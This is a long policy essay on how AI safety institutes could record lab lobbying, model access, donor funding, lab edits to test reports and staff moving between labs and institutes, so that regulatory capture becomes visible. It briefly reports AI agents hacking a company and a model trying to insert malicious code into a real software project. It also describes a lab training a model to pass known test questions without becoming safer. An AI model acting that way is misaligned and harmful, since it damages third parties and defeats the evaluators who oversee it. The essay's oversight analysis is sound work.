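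The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who represent foreign governments and other foreign interests to list their political contacts every six months, with the date, person, method and purpose of each. They must also file material within 48 hours of circulating it. Violators can go to prison, yet the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2016 that registrants often filed late. The contact lists are a good model for the channel field but not for the content field, because registrants can usually state the purpose in a phrase.

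None of these five rules requires recording the official's answer or the outcome. An institute would have to add both fields itself to show whether a request worked.

### Who should write it

Under the FCC's rule, the company writes the summary, which saves officials' time and puts the company's argument in its own words. The FCC also argued that the people who make complex legal and technical points are best placed to summarise them. Marcus Spectrum, drawing on 25 years' experience at the agency, objects that a company has mixed motives about revealing what it said, or that it said anything. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, surveyed their practice in 2014 and found that all but two agencies placed the duty on their own staff.

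International IDEA's *Regulating government affairs* recommends that policymakers record their meetings independently of lobbyists. Two accounts are safer than one, but two full accounts of every contact would double the work, so it would be better to divide the fields between the lab and the institute. The lab should write the request, the reasons and the list of documents, because it knows what it wanted. The institute should correct any errors and then write the answer and the outcome, because only it knows why it changed a report. If the accounts conflict, as they did when colleagues disputed Segarra's minutes at the New York Fed, the institute should publish both so that readers can at least see what the disagreement is about.

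The British and American institutes cannot compel a lab to write anything, but they can make filing a term of the access agreement. If the lab hasn't filed after two working days, the evaluator should write the whole record and note that the lab did not file. ACUS similarly allows agencies to ask outsiders for summaries but holds the agency responsible for adequate disclosure either way.

### Which exchanges to leave out

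Testers and engineers may exchange hundreds of messages during a test. If they had to record each one, they would spend much of their time on paperwork, and readers would struggle to find the few messages that mattered. But an exemption like Ireland's for technical matters would exclude nearly everything, since labs can make their most valuable requests in technical language.

In general, an exchange should be recorded if it contains or supports a request for the institute to choose differently, and should otherwise be exempt. "Our server will be down until three" is exempt because it asks for no such change. "Please drop the biology tests, because they overload our server" needs a record, even if the tests do overload the server and the same engineer sent both messages. Exempt exchanges can stay in an ordinary internal log, which an auditor can sample at random to check whether testers are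 applying the distinction honestly.

The FCC draws a similar line for questions about timing. A company can ask when a decision is due without filing a notice. If it explains why the timing matters to it, or suggests a date, the FCC treats the question as an attempt to influence the case. This rule would suit an institute well, because a lab's question about when a report comes out is harmless on its own but may not be if the lab adds that it is launching on the 12th.

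Some other FCC exemptions in eCFR's *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings* would also transfer:

- **Classified information.** The FCC exempts it from disclosure. An institute should still complete the record and keep it where a cleared auditor can read it.
- **Emergencies.** Someone reporting a danger to life can speak first, provided that staff promptly put a summary in the file. A lab that discovers a test agent attacking a real company should call at once and leave the record until afterwards.
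- **Risk of reprisal.** The FCC protects individuals who speak in confidence for fear of retaliation. A lab employee who warns testers about hidden results needs the same protection, and publishing that contact would be a disaster for the employee.
- **Information that officials ask for.** The FCC relaxes its rules here but still generally requires disclosure of new information. For an institute, a lab's plain answer to a tester's question can stay in the internal log unless a change request comes with it.

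With these exemptions, the work seems manageable. If an institute tests 15 models a year, each test produces ten change requests, and the institute spends half an hour recording each one, it would spend 75 hours a year, or about two weeks of one person's time. The number of requests is a guess, and a disputed test could produce many more. But UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and even ten times as much work would take less than one full-time employee. When the FCC extended its rule, AT&T objected that summarising old arguments was repetitive and burdensome. The FCC replied that most companies already filed at least a token notice. It also let them cite the page of an earlier submission instead of repeating it, and an institute could allow the same.

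The duty should start when the institute begins to design a test. Murphy (2014) argues that American agencies settle much of their policy before they formally propose a rule, which deprives public interest groups of information they need to influence it. By the time an institute has a draft report, a lab may already have persuaded it not to test for something. ACUS advises agencies not to restrict contact before they propose a rule, because such contact helps them gather information and write better proposals. That is a fair argument against banning early conversations but a weak one against recording them, and ACUS allows agencies to disclose early contacts.

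### How soon to publish

The FCC requires notices within two business days so that other companies can respond before it decides. An institute should adopt the same deadline for completing the record, because people forget details and can more easily leave out awkward ones later. It should wait longer to publish, because a record of a request about an unfinished test could reveal a preliminary finding or an attack that still works.

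The institute should publish its record of a lab's requests on the day the test report comes out, so that readers can compare the requests with the result. Some tests never lead to a public report, so there must also be a fixed deadline, perhaps six months after testing ends. Otherwise, a request that persuaded the institute to publish nothing would stay secret forever. If part of a record has to remain confidential, the institute should still publish the rest on time. The FCC similarly requires a redacted copy with any confidential filing.

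Requests in the last few days deserve more care because nobody has much time to question them. In roughly the last week before a decision, the FCC bans most private contact about it. Officials can still ask for information, but the company must file its notice the same day, and others have until the next business day to reply. The FCC considered a stricter rule but rejected it because important problems sometimes turn up late. Late contact can also help an institute, as it did when the call about the outdated filter came a week before publication and improved the report. A sensible rule for institutes would require them to record any contact in the final week the same day and have someone outside the testing team approve any resulting change.

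### Tracing a lab's wording into a report

A full record of a lab's request can help outsiders find its effects on the institute's report. They would compare each dated draft of the report with the next and list every change. For each change, they would search the lab's earlier submissions for the same words or idea. Then they would look for other possible origins, such as the institute's previous reports, a technical standard or another lab's comments. Finally, they would check whether the evidence in the report supports the institute's stated reason for the change.

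Software can help with long documents, but it can also hide what matters. A common measure of how alike two passages are is:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer passage)

Suppose a lab persuades an institute to delete "serious" from the sentence "Testers found a serious weakness in the safeguards against biological misuse." The original has 77 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Deleting the word and the space after it takes eight edits, so the similarity is 1 − 8/77, or about 0.90. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 0.85 to check whether its software had extracted the same passages as human readers. That was reasonable for this purpose, but a search for softened findings that used the same threshold would treat the two versions as a match and miss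 the change the lab had obtained. The overall percentage of changed text, which Haeder and Yackee measured for federal rules, would barely move either. Institute reports are few and fairly short, so people should read every edit.

Even an exact match between the lab's wording and the institute's final text does not by itself prove capture. The lab may have copied the phrase from an earlier report by the institute, or both may have taken it from the same standard. The testers may have already found the error that the lab's email pointed out, or they may have accepted the lab's wording because it was more accurate.

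An institute may thank a lab for its feedback in a report and still have ignored it. Tran and colleagues, who analysed 2,664 public comments sent to American agencies about AI, cite computational studies of other rules that found at best weak links between what commenters requested and the final text. They also describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two thirds of cases where agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. The outcome field should therefore point to the exact sentence that changed.

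Missing matches are just as hard to interpret. If a lab gets a paragraph deleted, none of the lab's wording will appear in the final text, and an evaluator can accept a lab's argument but express it differently. Tran and colleagues also found that business commenters supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. That mildly eases the worry that companies flood officials with research, but the study covered public comments, and a company with a weak argument might prefer to make it privately.

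### Requests that go around the record

A strict record gives labs a reason to use channels it doesn't cover. In Canada, companies didn't have to report a contact that an official had initiated, so some people emailed officials "please call me" and treated the call as the official's idea. An industry representative told the Sunlight Foundation that this was a misreading, because the email had initiated the contact. Some officials also preferred to avoid registered lobbyists and deal directly with their clients, who often didn't have to register. After Canada tightened its law in 2008, the number of active registrations fell and did not return to its earlier level. The foundation suspects that the stricter rules put people off, though that year's financial crisis may also have reduced lobbying.

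Some of these gaps would close if the duty to record depended on what the lab asks for rather than how it asks. A WhatsApp message, a remark at a conference and a formal letter would all need a record if they contained a change request. The duty should also apply no matter who called whom. Two people who both want to hide a call could still agree not to write it down.

An institute can make hiding the call less useful. Its document system should save every draft automatically and require a reason for any change to a test plan, finding, sentence or publication date. If a lab asked for the change, the system should also require the number of the record of that request. An evaluator who took an unrecorded call would then have to either refuse the request or invent a reason for granting it. Under a loosely similar rule, the FCC must disregard information from another federal agency when it makes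 a decision if that agency won't allow the information to be disclosed. People can't really forget what they have heard, but they may find it awkward to act on something they aren't allowed to mention.

A lab could also influence the institute indirectly, by asking a minister or a White House adviser to raise a concern on its behalf. According to Marcus Spectrum, companies that wanted to influence the FCC used to take their complaints to another federal agency, which passed them on without naming the source. The record should therefore include change requests from inside government and name any company the official is speaking for. If the official won't say, the evaluator should record that too.

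Evaluators themselves may respond by writing less. This is a reasonable worry because evidence given to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry suggested that informal messaging was widespread across government, and Transparency International UK sees little sign that it has stopped. Contact rules also don't guarantee that senior officials will behave well. California's utilities regulator had such rules, but it had to hire the law firm Strumwasser & Woocher to review them after revelations of allegedly improper private meetings between commissioners and the companies they regulated.

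The record needs only the lab's request, the institute's answer and the reason for the result. It can leave out officials' half-formed opinions, which account for some of the usual fear of writing things down. Testers should be able to argue among themselves about whether a weakness is serious without publishing the argument. Some institutes may also want to record calls. The FCC rejected this in 2011 as impractical, and broadcasters warned that it would inhibit conversation. Storage is much cheaper now, but recording would still inhibit conversation, and recordings of calls about working attacks would attract thieves.

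An auditor can detect some missing records without monitoring calls. Suppose that in one year an institute makes 200 substantive changes to its drafts after showing them to labs, and links 120 of the changes to recorded requests. If it makes 200 such changes the next year but links only 30, either the testers have become much better at finding their own mistakes or people have stopped recording what labs ask for. The auditor could then pick 20 of the unexplained changes and ask the evaluators and the lab, separately, where each one came from. This would not catch an evaluator who heard the lab's objection early and left the word "serious" out of the first draft. To catch that, the auditor would have to compare the first draft with the raw test results.

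## Recording model access, lab money and lab comments on test reports

A lab can put pressure on an institute without lobbying anyone. It can supply a model late, withhold it, or restrict what testers may examine. It can help pay for research the institute wants. It may also get to comment on a report before publication, which makes a request for softer wording look routine. Most of this would not appear in records of meetings and calls.

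### What the published agreements leave out

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran UK AISI, published a memorandum of understanding with each of three labs. Little of their text concerns testing. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one clause on the institute, in which the two sides agree to continue their joint research on capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information. The strongest commitment is in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), in which Google DeepMind promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models for 36 months.

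None of the three defines how early testers get a model or how deeply they can examine it. They also have no terms on keeping test results confidential, whether the lab can review a draft, or who decides whether to publish. All three are voluntary and not legally binding. Each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so stricter terms may exist in documents the public can't see.

Most of the text is about other things the government wants from the labs. Google DeepMind and DSIT planned to explore a version of Gemini for government departments and another based on England's national curriculum. OpenAI might take part in the government's AI Growth Zones. A minister who has signed such a document has a reason to avoid annoying the lab, even if the lab never mentions testing. DSIT stated that the Google DeepMind agreement would not help or harm the company in competitions for government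 contracts. That statement protects rival suppliers but doesn't cover test reports.

The Commerce Department has described the American agreements in press releases, beginning in 2024 with NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic deals "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Outsiders would need the old and new texts to tell whether the labs gained more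 say over the results.

NIST did disclose that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It also said that labs frequently supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The commerce secretary had also made the centre the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, so the centre has to stay on good terms with the labs while finding fault with their products.

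An institute should publish its access agreements in full, except for passages that would reveal security arrangements or a product. A reader should be able to find out from them:

- how long before release the lab will supply a model, and with what depth of access;
- what the testers must keep secret, and for how long;
- whether the lab sees a draft report, and how many days it has to respond;
- who decides whether to publish if the two sides disagree.

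Publishing these terms would not expose any particular weakness, so there is little reason to hide them. The institute should also publish each amendment with its date. If reports stopped in April, for example, readers would want to know if a lab had gained the right to block them in March.

### The models that did not arrive

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra at about the same time. The Cabinet Office responded that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

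At first, withholding the model looked like Anthropic's own choice. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model although it gave similar American organisations access. Anthropic wrote only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

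On 24 September, Politico reported another explanation, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic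 had declined to submit a model. It is less clear what OpenAI did.

The official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before labs shared the models with partners, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". In June the same office and the White House science office had already asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But UK AISI's test of Astra is hard to reconcile with a policy covering every model, unless American testers had finished with it first.

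On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The 17-day lapse in access matches the time between the two newspaper reports, but for Mythos 5.1 the lapse had begun more than three weeks before the first report.

A complete log of contacts between UK AISI and the labs would have missed the request, because the White House made it to two companies and the institute took no part. The log might even have misled readers. In July UK AISI had caught Anthropic's Mythos 5 trying to insert malicious code into a real software project, and in September the company withheld the model's next version. The White House's policy is a better explanation than retaliation, but the public learned of that policy from anonymous sources, and someone who saw only those dates could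 reasonably suspect the company of retaliating.

The episode would be evidence of capture only if a lab trying to avoid a test had encouraged the White House to make the request. Nobody has reported that, and American lobbying filings are too vague to rule it out.

### A log of access

To spot this kind of pressure, an institute has to record access it did not get. The table shows an invented entry for a case like the one in September.

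| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and release date | The lab's new model, 1 September |
| Access the institute wanted | 20 working days, grey-box, with the cyber classifiers off |
| Access it got | None before release; 20 working days from 12 October |
| Reason the lab gave | A foreign government asked it to wait |
| Evidence for the reason | The lab showed the institute's director the request |
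| Alternative the lab offered | Results of its own hacking tests |
| Effect on the findings | No independent finding on hacking ability at launch |

The testers should write down what access they want before they speak to the lab. Otherwise they may ask only for what they expect to get, and the log will show no refusals. Fear of losing access can limit their requests even if the lab never threatens to withdraw it. A dated list also lets an auditor see whether the institute wanted less after a difficult year with a lab.

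*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for private evaluators. An evaluator who needs more information would record what they requested, when and why, and the implications for the assessment. A company that objects would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would decide. UK AISI has no arbitrator and can't compel a lab to comply, so its only remedy is to tell people what it did not get.

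The final report should also separate what passed, what failed and what the testers could not assess. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information. This is especially important when a lab gives partial access, which is easier to overlook than a refusal. If a lab gives testers 15 days with one model and five days with the next, and they find half as many weaknesses in the second, the second model may be safer or the testers may have run out of time.

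Evaluators outside government already get access only at the developer's discretion, and it has rarely started more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In the summer of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had hacked another company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI did agree to extra visits, which extended the work from two days to six. Knowing about both the restrictions and the extra visits helps readers judge the findings.

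UK AISI publishes much less about its access. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for in-depth access that included "non-public tooling and safeguard details", but readers can't tell from it whether either lab gave more or less access than the year before.

### Who pays for research, and who picks the winners

UK AISI's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project, as do public bodies and charities. Companies whose models UK AISI tests therefore help finance a fund that UK AISI set up and runs.

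The institute also runs the grant selection process. When OpenAI announced its contribution, it said the money would not influence that existing process and would fund additional projects that had already been vetted. If so, OpenAI could hardly have steered that round of grants. It could still have some influence over later rounds, because an institute hoping for another £5.6 million has a reason to choose topics the company likes and to stay on good terms with it.

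This money seems to give labs less leverage than model access does, because it goes to outside researchers and UK AISI could keep testing models without it. But it could still lead to the academic capture that many experts mentioned to Wei and colleagues, if researchers who rely on the fund become reluctant to criticise its donors.

For each donor, the institute should publish the sum, any conditions, and whether the gift is cash or computing credits, which cost a cloud company less than their list price. It should name the people who set the research priorities and scored the applications, and disclose their ties to labs. It should also record why any highly scored proposal was not funded. A donor could discourage research into its own safeguards, for example, without interfering with the winning projects, so a list of winners alone would not reveal it.

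The same rules should cover free engineering help and discounted services. Kalkar and colleagues want funding arrangements that separate those who pay from those who evaluate. At an institute, the people who negotiate with donors would then have no part in writing test reports. Kalkar and colleagues also endorse a proposal that evaluators should not assess a company if they or their immediate family hold shares in it.

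Some members of the UN's scientific panel on AI reportedly have funding ties. Readers can see from a list of these ties who might have something to lose, but they also need to know which conclusions each person worked on. An institute should therefore link its funding records to its reports, so that someone reading a report on OpenAI's model can see what OpenAI was paying for at the time.

### A log of changes to reports

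Labs have good reasons to comment on a draft, and the institute should let them. What matters is which comments changed the report. The log needs the finding before and after each change, the reason the lab gave, and the institute's judgement of what the change did. These entries are invented:

| Before | Lab's reason | After | What the change did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave dangerous answers to 34 of 50 questions | Four of the answers were wrong and would not work | 30 of 50 questions | Corrected an error |
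| A described sequence of prompts defeats the filter within minutes | The lab has not fixed the flaw | A simple attack defeats the filter within minutes | Protected a secret |
| The safeguards would not stop a determined novice | Readers might misunderstand the sentence | The safeguards could be stronger against determined users | Softened a conclusion |

The institute should count a milder finding as softened unless it can show otherwise. To call a change a correction, it should point to test data or other evidence that the original statement was false. To say that a change protects a secret, it should explain how the deleted words would help an attacker or a competitor, and check that the new text describes the weakness as equally serious. In the second entry, the reader no longer learns how the attack works but still learns that it is simple and takes minutes. If the lab had also persuaded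 the institute to delete "within minutes", that second change would need its own entry.

The log should cover refused requests too, because a long run of refusals is some evidence that the institute can resist pressure.

Accurate corrections can still distort a report if the lab chooses which errors to point out. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, five that make the model look too dangerous and five that make it look too safe. The lab knows its model well and spots all ten, but reports only the first five. Every correction is accurate, but the final report still makes the model look too safe. The log would reveal this pattern if it recorded whether each correction made the model look safer or more dangerous. The institute could reduce the problem by asking someone outside the testing team to look specifically for errors in the lab's favour.

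METR has shown how an evaluator can revise its work openly. It reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix explaining the process and the differences between the two. Anthropic had shared non-public material with METR, but the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

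An institute can also say that it has received confidential information without revealing it. In an earlier review of Anthropic's work, METR listed the unredacted documents it had seen and mentioned a checklist that the company had completed but METR could not publish. Readers therefore knew that METR had the company's answers.

UK AISI has shown that it will publish bad news about a lab's model. After the July incident with Mythos 5, it released a report on what happened, then an account of its security improvements, and in October *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026). Anthropic carried out its own analysis. A change log would make such reports more useful by showing whether AISI and Anthropic had commented on each other's drafts, and what changed as a result.

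### The case for secrecy

The strongest argument against publishing these records is that some of the information is dangerous. A description of an attack can help criminals until the lab fixes the flaw, and the same attack may work on other companies' models. Even in a careful log, an entry showing that the institute removed a paragraph about biology filters at the lab's request would direct attackers to those filters. An unexplained delay to a report suggests that the lab has not yet fixed a flaw.

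Labs also have legitimate trade secrets. Testers may see how a safeguard works, and a rival could use those details to copy something the lab spent a lot of money developing. An access log published immediately would reveal when each lab was about to launch a model. If CAISI had named the unreleased models it tested, every competitor would have learned what the labs were working on.

Another risk is that labs will stop taking part, since access to UK AISI is voluntary and a company may want to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues, who favour detailed public reports, accept that less disclosure may make labs more willing to host evaluators. An undisclosed test can still benefit the public by leading a lab to fix a dangerous flaw.

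How much this matters depends on how many labs would leave. Suppose an institute tests 12 models a year and, because its records are secret, softens four of the reports without anyone knowing which. If publishing the records stopped the softening but lost the institute access to three models, readers could rely on all nine remaining reports. That would be clearly better than 12 reports that each have a one in three chance of having been softened. If the institute lost access to nine models, though, it would be better to keep the records secret and get the flaws in those models fixed. The labs that left would probably also be the ones with the most to hide.

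There is little direct evidence about how labs would react. Anthropic gave METR confidential material, and METR published an unfavourable conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with broad internal access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment. This suggests that some labs can tolerate public criticism, though they may fear it more when it comes from a government. Labs also increasingly need outside testers. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators in their model evaluations, and Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. But a lab could meet such requirements by hiring a private firm, so it might still stop working with a strict institute.

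Amodei has proposed letting a lab redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not letting it redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Commercial sensitivity is a worryingly broad category, because bad news about a product is always commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction was material to the evaluation's conclusions. An institute should adopt both safeguards, and should let a lab hide how an attack works or how a product is built, but never how serious a weakness is.

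### Three levels of release

Most of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny disappears if different items come out at different times. Kalkar and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the company and an oversight body receive the full findings, other bodies see what they need, and the public gets a structured statement of the result and its limits. For detecting capture, that statement would be too thin, because it would not show what the lab had changed. The following division gives the public more:

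| Subject | Public at once | Public after a delay | Open only to an independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Terms of the agreements; for released models, the dates and depth of access, with refusals and reasons | The same facts about unreleased models | Model internals, safeguard designs, classified reasons for a refusal |
| Money | Donors, sums, conditions, names of those who choose, grants awarded | Scores and reasons for rejection, once a round closes | Confidential research proposals |
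| Reports | Number of change requests of each type; every softened conclusion, before and after | Original wording that describes a weakness | Working attacks that the lab can't fix; full drafts; raw test results |

For a test, "at once" means the day the report comes out. The institute should disclose that day which conclusions it softened after the lab commented, because readers need this to interpret the report and a lab will rarely have a security reason to hide a request for milder wording. If the original sentence contains a dangerous detail, the institute can replace that detail with a neutral description and publish the rest.

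Delayed items need a publication deadline. The institute could publish the wording about a weakness when the lab fixes it, or after 90 days, a common deadline in software security. If publication would still be dangerous then, the auditor could grant an extension, which the institute should disclose. Facts about an unreleased model could wait for its launch, but no longer than six months after testing ends. If the model is still unreleased then, the institute could leave out its name and any technical details. Without deadlines, temporary secrecy can last for years. The memo about OxyContin's approval, for example, took about 14 years to become public.

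The public should at least know how much material only the auditor can see. The institute could publish a numbered index that lists each withheld item under a broad heading, such as "biology safeguards", with the reason for withholding it. The White House's 28 messages to labs came to light through such an index in a lawsuit, but an institute should publish one without being sued.

Someone other than the institute's minister should appoint the auditor, since ministers also negotiate with labs about investment and public services. In Britain, Parliament could do it. The auditor would need security clearance, enough technical skill to understand a test, and the right to question testers and labs separately. Each year, the auditor should take a random sample of the entries marked as corrections or secrets, compare them with the drafts and test results, and publish how many were wrongly classified.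 If six of 30 entries marked as secrets turned out to be softened conclusions, the public would have good reason to distrust the rest, even without seeing any of the entries.

The auditor is one more person who could leak a lab's secrets, so the lab might object. But the lab has already trusted a team of testers with the same information, and the auditor can read the most sensitive files at the institute without taking copies. If the lab withdraws its model to avoid the audit, the access log should record that reason.

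## Recording job moves between labs and institutes

A lab can gain influence over an institute when either hires the other's staff. This movement of people between a public body and the industry it oversees is called the revolving door. An institute can hardly avoid it, because few people can test an advanced AI model and the labs employ many of them. It could bias the institute's work in three ways, each of which leaves a different trace.

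| What happens | Trace it could leave |
|---|---|
| A tester favours a lab she hopes to join | Milder decisions about that lab than about others, before she leaves |
| A former tester uses her contacts and inside knowledge for her new employer | Calls and requests from former staff; a lab that is oddly well prepared for unpublished tests |
| Someone from a lab brings its outlook into office | Dangers that nobody proposes to test; no request from any lab |

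### Testers who hope to join a lab

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many examiners later join the law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million applications to the examiner who decided each one, and the examiners to their later employers. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure comes from comparing decisions by the same examiner and adjusting for differences between firms. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not pick the easy ones from a favourite firm.

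Several checks make it unlikely that the pattern arose because examiners joined firms whose applications were good. Examiners were also more lenient to other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer, where they might also have hoped to work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, which they had chosen long before they saw the applications. The patents they granted to future employers received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this implies an explicit deal, because a tacit understanding would look the same in the data.

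AI safety institutes make too few decisions for anyone to repeat this study there. In the patent data, the smallest estimated effect is a rise in the chance of a grant from about 63% to 71.5%. A conventional statistical test would need about 470 decisions on future employers and 470 on other firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. An institute that tests 15 models a year would take more than 60 years to make that many decisions. A register of job moves at an institute will therefore be useful mainly for investigating individual cases.

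Job prospects can also make officials tougher. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator, through 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been harsher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than a middling one, was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's SEC cases, and with a greater likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. A lawyer who wants a firm to hire her for her skill in these cases has a reason to demonstrate it while she is at the SEC.

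On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when the lawyers who left for specialist firms were based in Washington, or when their new firms employed many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues had no data on investigations that the SEC dropped without filing charges, and dropping a case would be an easy way to do someone a favour.

It isn't clear which of these studies better predicts how an institute's staff would behave. As in the patent study, the organisation seeking a favourable decision is also a potential employer. But labs hire testers for their ability to break safeguards, so a tester can impress a lab by breaking the safeguards on its model. A tester who wants a job there might therefore test the model as hard as she can, then agree to a mild summary of what she found. An auditor should check the wording of the report as well as the test results.

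### After the move

Connections lose value when the contact leaves. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell immediately by 24% and stayed lower for a long time. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed when the senator left, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

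A former tester's knowledge may be more useful to a lab than her connections. If she tells her new colleagues which questions the institute asks about biological weapons, the lab can train its next model to refuse those questions without making it much safer. She could do this without contacting the institute, so a log of meetings or calls would not reveal it. The institute should list the unpublished tests each departing tester knew and add new questions when it tests her new employer's next model. If the model refused 95% of the old questions but only 70% of equally hard new ones, the institute would have good reason to investigate.

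Former SEC staff have to file a notice before they represent a company in front of the agency. Chicago Booth's *Should we stop the revolving door?* cites a count by the Project on Government Oversight of 789 such notices in five years, some filed within days of leaving the SEC. deHaan and colleagues quote one by a former deputy director of enforcement that names the case but blacks out the client. An institute could copy the rule, but it should not allow such redactions.

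Such notices also leave out private advice. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a large law firm, he could not appear before the agency for a year. POGO's *Former SEC enforcer joins major law firm* points out that he could still advise colleagues and clients privately. The former officials d'Este and colleagues found at lobbying firms had likewise stayed off the lobbying register.

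### People who arrive from labs

Several of UK AISI's leaders used to work at the labs it tests. In mid-2026 the institute listed Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, as a former head of OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

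The institute would probably be much worse at testing without such people. But the list of its leaders omits the dates of their jobs at labs, any shares they still hold, and any tests they have stayed out of. Shares are especially important because labs often pay staff partly in them. If a damning report cut a lab's value by 2%, a former engineer with £1 million of its shares would lose £20,000.

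The evidence on people who come from industry is thin but mildly reassuring. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) consider the research on the SEC's ordinary staff inconclusive and think senior hires are the neglected risk. This seems right for an institute too, because a senior person can decide that a whole category of danger isn't worth testing.

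Officials can also pick up the outlook of the people they work with, which is called cultural capture. ProMarket describes how SEC lawyers constantly deal with defence lawyers, who tend to be hostile to investor class actions, and rarely meet the lawyers who bring them. Testers similarly talk to a lab's engineers every week and may never meet anyone a model has harmed. A register can only show whether the people who choose the tests nearly all come from the same few companies. If they do, that would be a reason to ask outsiders what the tests miss.

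Officials can also lose their jobs because they used to work at a lab. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left as head of the US institute, then called CAISI, after less than a week. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, reports that sources told the Washington Post the administration had pushed him out because of his past at Anthropic, with which it was in conflict. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. If the sources are right, the government disqualified Burns because of his past employer, when it could have recorded the conflict of interest and kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

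### What British and American rules reveal

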